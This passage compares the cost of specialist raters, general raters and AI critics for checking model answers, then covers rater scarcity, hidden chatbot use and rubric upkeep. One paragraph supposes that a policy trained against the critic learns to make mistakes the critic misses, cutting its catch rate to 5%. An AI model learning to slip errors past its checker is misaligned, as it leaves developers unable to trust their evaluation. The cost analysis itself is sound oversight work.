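A specialist's pay can change the ranking. At the $24 an hour that Volga Partners advertises, a specialist would cost the developer $18 per answer and would rank above the general rater with a critic if a false alarm cost about $100 or more. But a specialist who accepts that rate may catch fewer errors than one who earns $300 an hour.

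Training against the critic could change the ranking even more. Suppose the policy learns to make mistakes the critic misses, so the critic catches only 5% of errors, while its false alarms and the specialist's results stay the same. A general rater who relies on the critic would then cost $1,050 per error before counting false alarms, almost twice as much as the specialist. The critic alone would still cost only $50 per error, but it would reject 16 good answers for every error it caught. The specialist would be the better choice once a false alarm cost more than about $31, down from $424.

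A method can also have a low cost per error caught and still miss many errors. The critic alone approves 740 answers, 100 of which are wrong. If a specialist then checked all 740 and caught 60% of those errors, each error caught would cost about $800, because the specialist would have to read more good answers to find each wrong one.

A developer can instead send specialists only the answers that the critic flags. In this example the critic flags 260 answers, of which 160 are good. If the specialist confirms 90 of the 100 real errors and wrongly upholds 16 of the false alarms, each confirmed error costs $193 if the upheld false alarms are harmless and $229 if they cost $200 each. At $200, this is cheaper per error than all three options in the table. But the specialist would spend 80 hours on the critic's false alarms, at a cost of $10,400 out of the $17,400 total, and would never see the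 100 errors that the critic missed.

### Delay, scarcity and upkeep

Expert work can be slow even when there is money to pay for it. Thomson Reuters took three months to get from its first experiments with the open-weight model to the finished model, and writing a rubric like PaperBench's would take several weeks of that time. Different experts can write rubrics at the same time, but Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write them well enough.

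Large suppliers have thousands of contractors, but few people may be qualified for a given task. Wang, Jung and colleagues note that it is hard to recruit people such as physicists with both a doctorate and industry experience. They also let each specialist contribute at most five tasks, to keep the set varied. With the same limit, 12,500 training prompts would need at least 2,500 specialists.

Some raters may secretly use AI. The ProfBench project banned language models at every stage, but such a ban is hard to enforce when people work from home, and 96% of the jobs listed on AITraining.jobs are remote. If a specialist pastes the answer into a chatbot and submits its rating, the developer pays $65 for a check that an AI critic could have done for 50 cents. The developer may also mistake the result for independent evidence, especially if several raters consult the same model and therefore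 agree. To detect this, developers could mix in answers with errors that popular chatbots are known to miss, and look for raters who miss the same errors.

Rubrics also have to be updated. A criterion about tax law can become wrong when the law changes, and PRBench's questions span 114 countries and territories. The ProfBench specialists wrote tasks that were difficult for leading models in July 2025, and a later model may make mistakes that no criterion covers. Criteria also become less useful as a test if models train on them, so both ProfBench and PRBench keep some of their material private.

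Even light maintenance of rubrics is expensive. If specialists spend 10 minutes reviewing each of 12,500 rubrics every three months, at $130 an hour, the work costs about $1.1 million a year, two-thirds of what it would cost to write the rubrics at an hour each.
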